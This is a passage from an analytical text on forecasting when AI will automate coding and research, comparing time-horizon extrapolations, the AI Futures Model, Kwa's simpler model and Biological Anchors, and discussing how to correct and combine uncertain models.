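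The authors also thought that going from one-week tasks to one-year tasks might be about half as hard as going from one hour to one week, because the longer tasks need few additional skills. Each step takes five to six doublings, and $0.9^6$ is about one half, so a 10% reduction per doubling fits this guess. titotal doubted the guess because AI systems learn from examples, and there are far more tutorials for short tasks than for year-long ones.

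### How well the past data choose a curve

When METR introduced the measure in March 2025, it found that an exponential fitted the horizons of models released since 2019 much better than a straight line or a hyperbola, which also reaches infinity at a finite date. That result does not settle the dispute, because a simple hyperbola is the special case of titotal's equation in which each doubling takes half as long as the last. The curve bends much less if each doubling takes only 10% less time than the last.

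titotal fitted two accelerating curves to the same data. In one, the horizon started at 9.5 minutes, the first doubling took 4.6 months and each later one took 8.4% less time. In the other, growth sped up more slowly and never reached infinity. Both had three adjustable numbers, both followed the past closely, and the difference in fit was negligible. By 2030 one of them gave an infinite horizon and the other a horizon of a few months. With only 11 data points, the record could not distinguish between them.

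The curve in AI 2027 differed from both of these, and its central values fitted the earlier data worse. AI 2027 also showed a graph whose curve ran close to the data. Lifland confirmed that the model had not produced this graph and that it was meant to give a rough sense of the forecast.

Part of the poor fit came from another assumption, that AI would speed up AI research before a superhuman coder arrived. titotal ran this part of the model backwards and found that it implied progress was 66% faster in 2025 than in 2022. Jurkovic's own estimate of the effect of AI assistance was 3% to 30%. The model also applied this speed-up to the runs with a "constant" doubling time, so they accelerated as well.

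To show how little the data constrain the choice of curve, titotal drew six, gave an argument for why each might be right, and endorsed none.

| Curve | Reaches Jurkovic's target | Reaches Lifland's target |
|---|---|---|
| Each doubling 20% shorter, ignoring the earliest data | mid-2026 | mid-2026 |
| AI 2027's accelerating curve, with research speed-ups | mid-2026 | end of 2026 |
| Constant doubling time, at the pace of 2024 and 2025 | mid-2027 | mid-2029 |
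| Gentle acceleration without an infinity | mid-2029 | mid-2031 |
| Constant doubling time, at the pace since 2019 | 2031 | 2035 |
| Growth that levels off at ten hours | never | never |

The mid-2026 dates have passed without a superhuman coder. The remaining dates in the table are still spread more widely than they would be if we used a single curve and varied its inputs over any plausible range.

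AI 2027 favored its other method, "benchmarks and gaps". This method estimated when AI would match the best humans on RE-Bench, METR's set of machine-learning research tasks. It then extrapolated time horizons from that point to a lower target and added time for several remaining gaps, such as handling larger software projects. titotal found that the forecasters had entered their own estimates of the RE-Bench date in the code instead of calculating it from past scores. Research speed-ups had a large effect here too, and removing them moved Lifland's median four years later.

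### Lifland's replies and revisions

Lifland and his co-author Daniel Kokotajlo thanked titotal, paid a $500 reward for the mistakes found, and agreed that the public graph was misleading. They kept their main conclusion, that a superhuman coder by 2027 was a serious possibility. They said the RE-Bench dates drew on past scores as well as judgment. An unconstrained fit would have put the highest possible score at about 0.5, which made no sense because reference solutions already scored 1.0.

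They conceded that their choice of accelerating curve was fairly arbitrary, but argued that some acceleration was likely. Extending a horizon from 100 years to 1,000 seems much easier than extending it from one day to ten, because someone who can manage a century-long project presumably already has most of the skills needed for a longer one. They also thought estimating an important effect by judgment was better than leaving it out for lack of data.

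The argument about centuries is reasonable, but it supports acceleration only at very long horizons. AI 2027's early dates depended on acceleration that began at a horizon of 15 minutes. Lifland's revised model, released in June 2025, partly addressed this problem. It used a range of values for $\alpha$ and allowed acceleration to begin at different horizons, with about a 90% chance that it would begin eventually. The medians of his two methods moved to 2029 and 2030, though the methods still gave a 25% to 40% chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027.

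### The AI Futures Model

In December 2025 the forecasters replaced both methods with one larger model, the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), which divides the future into three stages. In the first, AI takes over coding, and the stage ends when an automated coder exists. The second ends when AI matches the best human researchers in research taste, which is skill at choosing research directions and experiments and learning from the results. In the third, AI improves itself without human researchers.

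The model uses time horizons only to estimate how much effective compute an automated coder requires. A simulation then calculates when effective compute will reach that level. As effective compute grows, AI can do a larger share of coding tasks, so the company's programmers get more done. Their work and the computation available for experiments determine how much research the company completes. This research makes software more efficient, though each gain is harder than the last.

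With central values for its inputs, AI 2027's horizon method gave an arrival date for the superhuman coder of January 2027 on the accelerating curve and September 2028 with a constant doubling time. The new model gives December 2031. The AI Futures Project attributes the five-year difference between January 2027 and December 2031 to four changes.

| Change from the AI 2027 model | Approximate delay |
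|---|---|
| Less help from AI before the superhuman coder | 2 years |
| Computation for experiments as a limit on research | 1 year |
| Slower growth in computation and staff | 1 year |
| New values for other inputs, mostly about time horizons | 1 year |

The first two changes are structural and account for about three of the five years. In the old model, if AI permanently doubled the pace of research, efficiency also grew twice as fast permanently, with no diminishing returns. The forecasters had not noticed that they were assuming this. They also found a programming error in the old model's estimate of AI's help between 2025 and the arrival of the superhuman coder. Sampling the old model's inputs a million times would not have exposed either mistake.

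In the project's published sensitivity analysis, the date of the automated coder depends most on how quickly the doubling time shrinks, followed by the current doubling time and the horizon that an automated coder needs. Kokotajlo reported that keeping the doubling time constant in his own version delays the date by five years, to 2034. If he also uses the faster doubling time of recent years, about four months, the date is 2030.

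The required horizon is just as unclear. Kokotajlo was unsure whether an automated coder would need an 80% horizon of one month or 100 years. At a constant four months per doubling, that 1,200-fold increase would take almost three and a half years.

The same mathematics applies to how fast AI improves after it has taken over research. In AI 2027's model, each doubling of AI's contribution to research speed takes 0.7 times as long as the one before, so an endless series of doublings would take only 3.3 times as long as the first. When the new model counts only better research taste, with no gains from coding or extra computation, each doubling in the median case takes 20% longer than the last, so the total time has no limit. In 38% of simulations, however, the doublings still get shorter. We cannot tell from past measurements which is right, because nobody has observed AI doing research without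 people.

### A model with eight parameters

Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, thought that the AI Futures Model relied too heavily on time horizons. In February 2026 he published a model with eight parameters, compared with the AI Futures Model's 33, in METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032*. Kwa reports that one of the 33, which controls whether time horizon doublings get easier or harder, could move the predicted arrival of the automated coder from 2028 to 2049. He doubts that anyone can estimate this parameter well, because the idea of a time horizon is too vague.

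Kwa's model forecasts the share of AI research and development tasks that AI can do, $f$, using two equations:

$$\frac{dS}{dt} = \left(\frac{L}{1-f}\right)^{\alpha} C^{\zeta}\, S^{1-\beta}$$

$$f = \sigma\big(v\,(\ln(CS) - \ln E)\big)$$

$S$ is the efficiency of software, $L$ is human labour and $C$ is computation, so $CS$ is effective compute. $E$ is the effective compute at which AI can do half the tasks. The function $\sigma$ is an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a share between 0 and 1.

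The first equation gives the rate at which software improves. People work only on the tasks that AI can't do, so their labour counts for more as $f$ rises: twice as much when AI does half the tasks and a hundred times as much when AI does 99%. The exponent $\alpha$ (unrelated to the $\alpha$ in titotal's equation) sets how much extra labour helps, $\zeta$ sets how much extra computation helps, and $\beta$ sets how much harder software becomes to improve.

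In the second equation, $v$ determines how quickly better AI turns into more automation. For $f$ to rise from 50% to 99%, effective compute must grow by a factor of $99^{1/v}$. Kwa puts $1/v$ between 1.5 and 4.2, so the factor is between about 1,000 and 240 million. He estimates that in early 2026 software efficiency was growing fivefold a year and computation 2.6-fold, so effective compute was growing 13-fold. At that rate, $f$ would take between 2.7 and 7.5 years to rise from 50% to 99%.

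Kwa ran the model with inputs drawn independently from such ranges, and the median date for 99% automation was in 2032. His sensitivity analysis varied each input in turn while sampling the others, and only $v$ and $\beta$ mattered much. He put $\beta$ between 0.3 and 1. After a thousandfold gain in efficiency, the same research effort produces percentage growth about 8 times slower if $\beta$ is 0.3, and 1,000 times slower if it is 1.

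The relative importance of labour and computation made little difference, although researchers argue about it a lot. Kwa explains that both grow quickly in the model, so progress is fast whichever matters more.

Kwa's result is close to the AI Futures Model's without using time horizons, which is some evidence that the larger model's date does not depend on them alone. It is weaker evidence that the date is well established, because Kwa's model cannot be sensitive to accelerating time horizons, which he deliberately excluded. Leaving out a doubtful parameter narrows the range of answers without reducing the real uncertainty. Some of the same uncertainty is also present in $v$, because nobody has measured how a gain in effective compute translates into automated work.

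The small model has other limits. Kwa spent about 15 hours on it and calls its inputs educated guesses. He could not test it on past data, because AI did very little AI research before 2025. He concludes that any reasonable model will predict superhuman AI researchers before 2036 unless progress stalls or someone deliberately slows it down. His example of a stall is growth in computation and staff slowing around 2030 while companies find no new way to improve their models. Someone who thinks that likely can accept the equations without expecting superhuman AI researchers before 2036.

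### Forecasting from research speed-up and revenue

In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo moved his median forecast for the automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland brought his forward by a similar amount. One reason was that METR had released a larger set of tasks and new measurements. A later 2026 update moved the dates only slightly but changed how the model produced them. In it, the project listed two "huge weaknesses" of time horizons: it is unclear what horizon an automated coder would need, or whether any finite one would be enough, and people disagree strongly about whether the trend accelerates.

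The project therefore added two other ways to estimate the effective compute that an automated coder requires. Its favourite is coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers at AI companies. An uplift of 1 means no help, so the forecasters extrapolate the uplift minus 1. If this excess doubles every $T$ months, the wait is

$$T \times \log_2\left(\frac{U_{\text{target}} - 1}{U_{\text{now}} - 1}\right)$$

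Kokotajlo estimated a current uplift of 2, a doubling time of five months, and an uplift of 20 for an automated coder. The excess over an uplift of 1 must grow from 1 to 19, which takes just over four doublings, or 21 months. The table changes one of his inputs at a time, using other figures from the same update.

| Change | Months to an automated coder |
|---|---|
| None | 21 |
| Current uplift of 1.04 | 44 |
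| Current uplift of 4 | 13 |
| Doubling time of 3.5 months | 15 |
| Uplift of 32 for an automated coder | 25 |

The target matters much less here than it did for time horizons, because the forecasters are choosing between 20 and 32, not between a month and a century. The greatest uncertainty is about the present uplift. The figure of 1.04 is the low end of a METR study that found uplifts of up to 1.2. METR suspected its results were too low, because developers who expected AI to help them were less willing to take part. The figure of 4 is an average from a survey of employees at the AI company Anthropic, who may overestimate how much AI helps them.

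This table also shows how changing one assumption at a time can mislead. Surveys of Anthropic's employees put uplift at 1.25 and then at 4 seven months later, which implies a doubling time of two months. Kokotajlo raised this to 3.5 months to allow for one unusually capable model, then to five because other researchers he respects thought growth was slower. Someone who rejects the survey's figure of 4 should also doubt the doubling time derived from it, but the test changes only the current uplift, to 1.04.

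In the other new method, the forecasters relate the leading AI company's annual revenue to the Epoch Capabilities Index, a combined score on many benchmarks, and guess what revenue a company would have when it first builds an automated coder. Revenue had grown tenfold for every 15 points on the index. The index was rising by 15 points a year, so revenue would grow tenfold a year if both trends continued. The forecasters expected a slowdown and used five- to sevenfold annual growth.

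The growth rate matters more than the target here as well. In December 2025 the project noted that revenue of $20 billion, growing 4.1-fold a year, would reach $100 trillion, close to the output of the world economy, around the end of 2031. Tenfold annual growth would bring that date forward by more than two years. At that rate, a tenfold error in the target would move the date by only one year.

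All three methods gave similar dates for the automated coder. Kokotajlo found this encouraging because he had chosen his inputs before seeing the dates they produced, though Lifland had seen some results of the simple uplift model before choosing his. The agreement is less impressive than it would be between three separate models, because the methods estimate the effective compute required in different ways but use the same simulation to work out when AI will reach it. A mistake in the simulation would affect all three dates. Each forecaster gave the methods different weights to reach a combined date.

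### New evidence about the speed-up

In November 2026, METR provided better evidence about how much AI speeds up AI research, after examining internal data at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR concluded the company's models were improving about twice as fast as they had from March 2024 to October 2025. Anthropic's index of benchmarks gave a figure of 1.9 times, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR attributed roughly 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI, but considered that share very uncertain.

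This surprised some forecasters and is hard to reconcile with Kwa's inputs. According to thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times during the year. Kwa's highest value for $\alpha$ is 0.35, so doubling effective labour raises research output by at most 27%. Either AI had automated much more work by October than Kwa assumed for January, or labour matters more than he thought.

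Coding uplift can be much larger than the acceleration in a company's overall progress. In informal polls, Anthropic employees said that the newest model let them work up to 12 times as fast, yet the company's progress only doubled. METR treated the polls as very weak evidence. The index behind METR's own figure covers tasks that are easy to check and may exaggerate the improvement. Progress between 2023 and 2025 may also have been unusually slow, which would make the recent pace look faster by comparison. Outsiders cannot check the conclusion because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR considered most useful.

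### Measuring horizons above 16 hours

The model still uses time horizons as one of its three methods, but the measurements became less reliable as AI systems improved. In May 2026 METR added a warning to its chart that values above 16 hours were unreliable. To measure a horizon, METR needs some tasks that the system can do and harder ones that it can't. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 could already solve some of the hardest tasks in the set, and the newsletter Understanding AI reports that the confidence interval for its horizon ran from 5 to 66 hours. The ends of that interval are 3.7 doublings apart, which changes a forecast by 15 months if each doubling takes four months.

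Choices in the analysis also matter more when few difficult tasks remain. In March, METR (2026) corrected a statistical mistake that had inflated recent models' horizons more than older ones'. The correction lowered some recent values by up to 20%, which delays a forecast by only about six weeks. The type of task matters far more. In January, METR (2026) noted that horizons for using a computer by looking at the screen were 40 to 100 times shorter than those for software. At four months per doubling, such work is roughly two years behind software.

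Measuring longer tasks is expensive because METR has to design each one and pay skilled people to complete it, which for a task of one work-year means paying for a year of work. Another difficulty, according to a comment on *You're gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR*, is that most tasks of over 16 hours are not self-contained. They depend on colleagues, earlier decisions and knowledge of the project, which benchmark designers usually remove so that a computer can score the result.

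METR released new measurements on 20 November 2026. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) write in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that capabilities are also getting harder to measure. The update includes more open-ended tasks and much longer ones, for which METR had to estimate how long humans would take. According to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), recent systems such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and horizons are doubling every 3.6 months. A work-year is 5.6 doublings from 40 hours, so at that rate horizons would reach it in 20 months, or the middle of 2028.

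The new tasks also test judgment, which that date does not account for. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked AI systems to design new evaluations, and its staff considered none of the designs useful. The systems also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. An AI that replaces researchers would need such judgment, though an automated coder might not.

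Time horizons may grow more slowly outside benchmarks. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam uses OpenAI's data on its staff's work to argue that the 80% horizon for real research tasks grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than extrapolations of METR's chart imply. The data cover only five months at one company, and employees may have changed the mix of tasks they gave to AI as it improved. But if horizons on real work double every eight months, the seven doublings in the first example would take 56 months instead of 28.

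## Combining models and allowing for a wrong model

Every forecast described so far depends on its model being right. The ten-step model's 0.4%, for example, is the chance of transformative AGI by 2043 if its steps and probabilities are right. Someone who is unsure of that needs a way to combine the 0.4% with the probability they would give if the model were wrong.

### The chance that an argument is wrong

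Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, studied this problem in scientific reports that give a catastrophe a tiny probability. Such a report can supply only the chance of catastrophe if its argument is sound. If $X$ is the catastrophe and $A$ means that the argument is sound, the overall probability is

$$P(X) = P(X \mid A)\,P(A) + P(X \mid \text{not } A)\,P(\text{not } A)$$

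Researchers used the same formula to combine the business students' judgments, with a related event in place of $A$.

Suppose a report puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion. A reader thinks there is a one in a thousand chance that its argument has a serious flaw, and a one in a thousand chance of catastrophe if it does. Multiplying the two gives one in a million, so the reader's estimate should be about a thousand times the report's.

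The chance that the report's argument is flawed may be higher than one in a thousand. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers if they all received as much scrutiny as the leading ones, and many serious flaws never lead to a retraction. People also get simple calculations wrong, even when lives depend on them. Hospital staff get the dose wrong in roughly 1% to 2% of the drugs they give. In a sample of papers from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal*, about 11% of the statistical results contained errors. Most were rounding or copying errors, which seldom overturn a conclusion, so the 11% figure is a poor guide to how often whole arguments fail.

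An argument can also fail when every calculation is correct. In 1954 American scientists expected the Castle Bravo nuclear test to yield 4 to 8 megatons, but it yielded 15, because their model left out a reaction involving one form of lithium. Lord Kelvin estimated from its heat that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old, at a time when nobody knew that radioactive decay produces heat. Ord and colleagues therefore divide the chance that an argument is sound into three parts:

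$$P(A) = P(\text{theory}) \times P(\text{model} \mid \text{theory}) \times P(\text{calculation})$$

Forecasts of AI have had problems with their calculations, their models and their underlying theories. AI 2027's forecasters found a programming error in their calculation, and their model did not include diminishing returns to research. Yudkowsky objected to the theory behind biological anchors, which compares computers with brains.

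### Particle colliders

Ord and colleagues' main example is the safety of particle colliders. Some people feared that the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider in New York State might create strange matter, a hypothetical substance that could turn the whole Earth into more of itself. Physicists replied that cosmic rays cause similar collisions throughout the universe without destroying the stars. An influential 1999 analysis used this argument to put the risk below two in a billion per year of operation.

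That analysis needed about 30 steps. If each had a one in 10,000 chance of containing an error, the chance of at least one error would be 0.3%, over a million times the risk the physicists had calculated.

In 2005, after the collider had run for five years, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed out a flaw in its safety case. It ignored the observer selection effect, which makes the Earth's survival weaker evidence of safety than it seems. They corrected for this and still put the risk below one in a trillion a year. This example supports Ord and colleagues' claim that experts can miss a serious flaw for years, but it also shows that a flawed argument can reach the right conclusion. The chance that an argument is unsound should therefore include only flaws large enough to change the answer.

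Physicists have given even smaller figures for the Large Hadron Collider. According to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), Michelangelo Mangano, who co-wrote a safety analysis of the collider, spoke of a probability below 10⁻⁴⁰ that it would create a disastrous black hole. Suppose there is a one in a billion chance that the physics is wrong, and a one in a billion chance of disaster if it is. The resulting risk of 10⁻¹⁸ is still tiny, but it is 10²² times Mangano's figure.

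One objection is that this reasoning would forbid everything, because nobody can rule out that dropping a pencil will destroy the world. Ord and colleagues answer that *not* dropping the pencil seems just as likely to destroy it, so the two risks cancel out. They also apply the reasoning to their own paper. Even if there is a 90% chance that they are wrong and readers should accept the report's estimate of one in a billion, a 10% chance that the right estimate is one in a million brings the combined estimate to about one in ten million.

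The weakest part of the method is the probability of disaster if the argument fails. Ord and colleagues admit that people have very little idea what this probability should be for the collider, yet the corrected estimate is proportional to it. AI forecasters have somewhat more information, such as surveys, other models and the history of technology.

### Correcting the 0.4%

The possibility of an ordinary mistake matters less for the ten-step model's estimate of 0.4% than it would for an estimate of one in a billion. If the model had a 1% chance of containing such a mistake, and the right answer in that case was 30%, the estimate would rise only to 0.7%. The possibility that the model's structure is wrong matters much more, because it is much more likely than an ordinary mistake.

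Suppose that someone gives the model a 30% chance of being structurally right, and would otherwise put the chance of transformative AGI by 2043 at 30%. Both figures are invented for illustration, though the second is within the range of 10% to 45% given by the essay contest's judges. The result is

$$0.30 \times 0.4\% + 0.70 \times 30\% = 0.12\% + 21\% \approx 21\%$$

Almost all of the 21% comes from the view held outside the model. Multiplying the model's output by ten, to 4%, would raise the answer only to 22%. The table shows how the answer changes with the two invented figures.

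| Chance that the model is right | Otherwise 10% | Otherwise 30% | Otherwise 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 0.5% | 0.7% | 0.9% |
| 90% | 1.4% | 3.4% | 5.4% |
| 70% | 3.3% | 9.3% | 15% |
| 30% | 7.1% | 21% | 35% |

A forecaster with an outside view of 30% would have to be at least 98% sure of the model to end up below 1%. Few people could be that sure of a ten-step model of an unprecedented event, so a very small output deserves no more confidence than the model that produced it.

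Even if the model is as likely to be too high as too low, correcting an error can take at most 0.4 percentage points off the estimate but can add dozens. The reverse is true for very high outputs. If a different model gave 99%, the same two invented figures, a 30% chance that the model is right and an outside view of 30%, would lower the estimate to about 51%. With those figures, the final answer always falls between 21% and 51%, whatever the model's output.

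The model still influences the forecast in this example, lowering it from 30% to 21%. Using the correction to dismiss any unwelcome number would be a mistake, because doubt about a model needs reasons. Critics of the ten-step model gave reasons such as the overlap between its steps on algorithms and computation, and its omission of events that could put slow AI progress back on course.

### Weighting several models

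The correction is a weighted average of two views. Forecasters with several models can extend it by multiplying each model's probability by its weight and adding the results.

Davidson did this with his semi-informative priors. He initially gave 30% weight each to models with trials defined by calendar years, researcher-years and computation, and 10% to AGI being impossible. He then updated the weights on the absence of AGI by 2020, which shifted weight away from models that had assigned a higher probability to AGI by that date.

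The table shows this for three first-trial probabilities that start with equal weights. Each calendar year since 1956 counts as a trial. To get the revised weights, we multiply each starting weight by the chance in the second column, then rescale the results so they add up to 100%.

| First-trial probability | Chance it gave of no AGI by 2020 | Revised weight | Chance of AGI by 2036 |
|---|---|---|---|
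| 1/10 | 12% | 7.4% | 18% |
| 1/100 | 61% | 36% | 8.9% |
| 1/1000 | 94% | 56% | 1.5% |

With equal weights, the average chance of AGI by 2036 is 9.5%. With the revised weights it is 5.4%, because the most optimistic prior has lost most of its weight.

Revising the weights barely separates models that all implied a long wait. If the choice is between 1/1000 and 1/10,000, the weights move only from 50% each to 49% and 51%. So the starting weights still matter a great deal, and Davidson says he set them by intuition. For his low estimate of 1% by 2036, he gave no weight to computation and 20% to AGI being impossible. For his high estimate of 18%, he gave computation 40%.

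The method can also give a lower forecast for a more optimistic first-trial probability when one of the options is that AGI is impossible. Suppose that this option starts with a weight of 20% and a single first-trial probability gets the other 80%. With a first-trial probability of 1/100, the chance of AGI by 2036 is 6.3%. With 1/10, it is 5.9%, because 64 years of failure would be so unlikely if AGI were possible that the weight on impossibility rises to 67%. Davidson takes this as a strong reason to avoid first-trial probabilities above 1/20.

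Cotra kept her weights fixed after choosing them. She set them by starting from the most demanding anchor and working down. She gave a 90% chance that the computation in the evolution anchor, or less, would be enough with 2020 algorithms, and an 80% chance for the long-horizon anchor or anything less demanding. She then divided that 80% among the long-horizon anchor and the four less demanding ones. Her weights left a 10% chance that even the evolution anchor was too low. She thought 25% was defensible, but could not see how anyone would defend 50%.

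She adjusted her weights by judgment to account for the absence of transformative AI in 2020, which ruled out about 30% of the lifetime anchor's probability and about 10% of the short-horizon anchor's. Under Davidson's method, starting weights of 5% and 20% for these anchors would have fallen to about 3.6% and 18.7%. The effect was small in 2020, but anyone who uses her mixture later should update the weights again, because larger training runs that don't produce transformative AI rule out more of the low-compute anchors' probability.

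The AI Futures Project also uses a weighted mixture to combine its three ways of estimating when an automated coder will arrive. Its forecasters give most weight to coding uplift because they find it easier to say how much uplift an automated coder would provide than what time horizon or revenue it would imply. But time horizons are easier to measure than uplift, and they reflect coding ability more directly than revenue does. The weights are based on the forecasters' opinions of each method's quality rather than its past accuracy. The forecasters could test their methods sooner than Davidson could test his priors, because they can compare uplift, horizons and revenue with new data each year.

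### Averaging two very different probabilities

Forecasters disagree about which kind of average to use. Suppose that one model gives transformative AI a 0.4% chance by some date and another gives it 50%. The ordinary average is 25%. The geometric mean of odds, which the discussion of AI catastrophe introduced, gives 6%:

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.004}{0.996} \times \frac{0.5}{0.5}} \approx 0.063, \qquad \frac{0.063}{1 + 0.063} \approx 6\%$$

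If the models make incompatible assumptions and one of them is right, the ordinary average is correct. A forecaster with equal confidence in each model thinks there is a 50% chance that the right probability is 0.4% and a 50% chance that it is 50%. *Average probabilities, not log odds* defends this kind of average for someone who hears 1% from one expert and 10% from another and doesn't know which to trust. In that example, the ordinary average is 5.5% and the geometric mean of odds gives 3.2%.

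The geometric mean also gives an overconfident model too much influence. If the first model's 0.4% fell to one in a billion, the ordinary average would stay close to 25%, but the geometric mean would fall from 6% to about 0.003%. A forecaster who used the geometric mean would lose the protection of Ord and colleagues' correction.

The case for the geometric mean is better when the numbers come from experts who have each considered all the evidence they know, including the chance that their own models are wrong. The geometric mean of odds also responds consistently to new evidence. Suppose both sources learn something that is three times as likely if transformative AI will arrive by the date as if it won't. Each source's odds triple, which raises their probabilities to 1.2% and 75%. The geometric mean of the odds also triples, as it would if the forecaster applied the evidence directly to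 the combined odds.

The ordinary average passes this test if the forecaster also revises the weights. With the old weights, the new probabilities average 38%, but applying the evidence directly to the earlier average of 25% gives 50%. The evidence was more likely under the optimistic model, so that model's weight should rise from a half to about two-thirds, which brings the average to 50% as well. Forecasters who average models should therefore update the weights as well as the models, as Davidson did.

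### Models that share inputs or authors

A second argument reduces the chance of a mistake only if it is unlikely to fail at the same time as the first. Suppose two models each have a 10% chance of being badly wrong. If they are independent, the chance that both are wrong is 1%. But if half of each model's 10% comes from an input they share, that chance is about 5.3%, so the second model provides much less reassurance.

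The safety analysis for the Large Hadron Collider is an example of more independent support. Ord and colleagues praise it for combining three arguments, each of which matters only if the ones before it fail. First, several physical theories imply that any tiny black hole would quickly evaporate. Second, a black hole that did not evaporate would probably keep an electric charge, and cosmic rays would already have revealed any danger from charged black holes. Third, if it neither evaporated nor kept its charge, the survival of dense stars shows that it could not consume the Earth quickly.

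Forecasts of transformative AI overlap much more. In his work on semi-informative priors, Davidson took the past fall in computing prices, the expected future fall and the highest spending figure from a draft of Cotra's report. He also used her estimate of the computation performed during evolution, and both relied on Carlsmith's estimate for the human brain. All three worked at Open Philanthropy and discussed each other's drafts, so their results are closer to one research programme's view than to three separate findings.

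According to the AI Futures Project, two later models, Davidson's 2023 model and Epoch AI's GATE, based their training requirements for AGI on the same method as Cotra's biological anchors. GATE's central date of 2034 is therefore weak support for an early date from Davidson's model. If that method greatly overestimates or underestimates the computation needed, both dates will be wrong in the same direction.

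A shared author can have a similar effect even if the equations differ. Ord and colleagues warn of expectation bias, in which researchers arrive at the answer they wanted or expected. The AI Futures Project's forecasters acknowledge that this may have influenced the inputs to their three methods. To reduce this bias, Ord and colleagues recommend that one team try to assess a risk objectively, that another try to show it is serious, and that the two repeatedly criticise each other's work. They also recommend that others repeat the calculations independently.

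### Adjusting a model's output by judgment

Many forecasters finish by adjusting the model's answer for everything they think it leaves out, and call the result their "all-things-considered" view. In December 2025 the AI Futures Project published such views alongside its model's output. Lifland moved his median for the automated coder from late 2030 to mid-2032, mainly to allow for unknown mistakes in the model and a possible shortage of training data. He also moved his 90th percentile from 2062 to 2085.

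Kokotajlo kept his median but spread his probability more widely. He gave about a 9% chance to dramatic change by the end of 2026 and a 6% chance to there still being no AGI in 2050. His intuition was that an automated coder was no more than five years away, and he thought his intuitions about AI had been good in the past. But he also wanted to err on the side of caution, and mentioned private information that suggested earlier dates.

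Mixing a model with a vaguer outside view has similar effects. A broad distribution centred on the same date as the model does not change the median but adds probability at both ends, as in Kokotajlo's forecast. If it is centred later, the median moves later and the late tail moves much further, as in Lifland's.

These adjustments can reflect real problems with a model. Lifland had also distrusted the earlier AI 2027 model, and his median for a superhuman coder was 2030, while the model's output was December 2028. Judged by the model that replaced it, his adjustment was in the right direction but too small.

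Lifland judged that his earlier adjustment had worked because his later views agreed with it. That agreement didn't show the adjustment was accurate, since no superhuman coder had yet arrived. Even if one did, a single date would be little evidence of whether his adjustments are usually the right size. Outsiders also can't assess private information, or tell whether an intuition has already influenced the inputs and is being counted twice.

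Forecasters can make an adjustment easier to question by working out what outside view it implies. In the project's later 2026 update, Brendan Halstead thought the model was too confident when it gave a 70% chance of an automated coder by January 2030 and nearly 90% by January 2035. He lowered these figures to 60% and 80%. Giving the model a 75% chance of being right, and otherwise using an outside view of about 30% by 2030 and 50% by 2035, would produce the same figures. Other combinations would too, and Halstead did not say that he used this one. But a critic can dispute the 75% or the 30% more easily than a general feeling that the model is too confident.

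## Comparing the estimates with what has happened since

We cannot know in 2026 whether a forecast for 2043 is right, but we can already check assumptions in the models behind it. A threshold model assumes growth rates for computation, which we can now compare with several years of data. A step model lists events, and we can check whether they are getting closer. Some forecasters have also predicted test scores and revenues a year ahead, which gives them a little of the practice that weather forecasters get every day.

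Estimates of AI's abilities can't be checked as early as estimates of spending or computation. METR (2026) calls acceleration in capabilities a lagging measure, because nobody can observe it until a model has the new abilities. It is also hard to tell how much of the acceleration came from AI's help with research, because human researchers and extra computation contributed too.

### The growth rates in Biological Anchors

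Cotra's 2020 report, Biological Anchors, can be checked most fully against later data. John Crox used Epoch AI's data, mostly from 2020 to 2025, to check the growth rates that Cotra and Davidson had assumed, and Astral Codex Ten applied his comparison to Cotra's report in February 2026. The table compares Cotra's central inputs, converted to yearly rates, with the measured rates.

| Factor | Cotra's yearly growth | Measured yearly growth |
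|---|---|---|
| Spending on the largest training run | 2.9-fold to 2025, then 1.4-fold | about 2.5-fold |
| Computation per dollar | 1.3-fold | 1.35- to 1.6-fold |
| Length of training runs | none | some |
| Efficiency of algorithms | about 1.3-fold | 3-fold |

Cotra's estimates of prices and of spending up to 2025 were close. Neither she nor Davidson allowed for companies spending longer on each training run, a small omission. Their serious error was to put algorithmic progress at about 30% a year, when Epoch measured about 200%.

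Astral Codex Ten reports that effective compute was expected to grow 3.6-fold a year and was measured to grow 10.7-fold. The measured figure combines 3.6-fold growth in physical computation with threefold growth in algorithmic efficiency. The expected figure may be a mistake, since it equals the measured growth in physical computation, and Crox's own report, *Takeoff speeds update crunch time*, puts growth in Davidson's original model at only about 2.5-fold. Still, 3.6-fold fairly describes Cotra's forecast, because her inputs imply about 3.5-fold growth a year until 2035.

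The next table shows how long each rate takes to cover the twelve orders of magnitude between GPT-3's 10²³ FLOP and a requirement of 10³⁵.

| Yearly growth in effective compute | Years needed | Date |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5-fold (Davidson's model, according to Crox) | 30 | 2050 |
| 3.6-fold (expected, according to Astral Codex Ten) | 22 | 2042 |
| 8.3-fold (the same, with only algorithmic progress corrected) | 13 | 2033 |
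| 10.7-fold (measured, according to Astral Codex Ten) | 12 | 2032 |
| 12-fold (measured, according to Crox) | 11 | 2031 |

Correcting the estimate of algorithmic progress alone removes nine of the 22 years. The two measured totals differ because Crox uses Epoch's headline figure for growth in physical computation, four- to fivefold a year, whereas Epoch's separate figures for spending and price multiply to only about 3.5-fold. Crox notes that the price figure depends on which years one measures.

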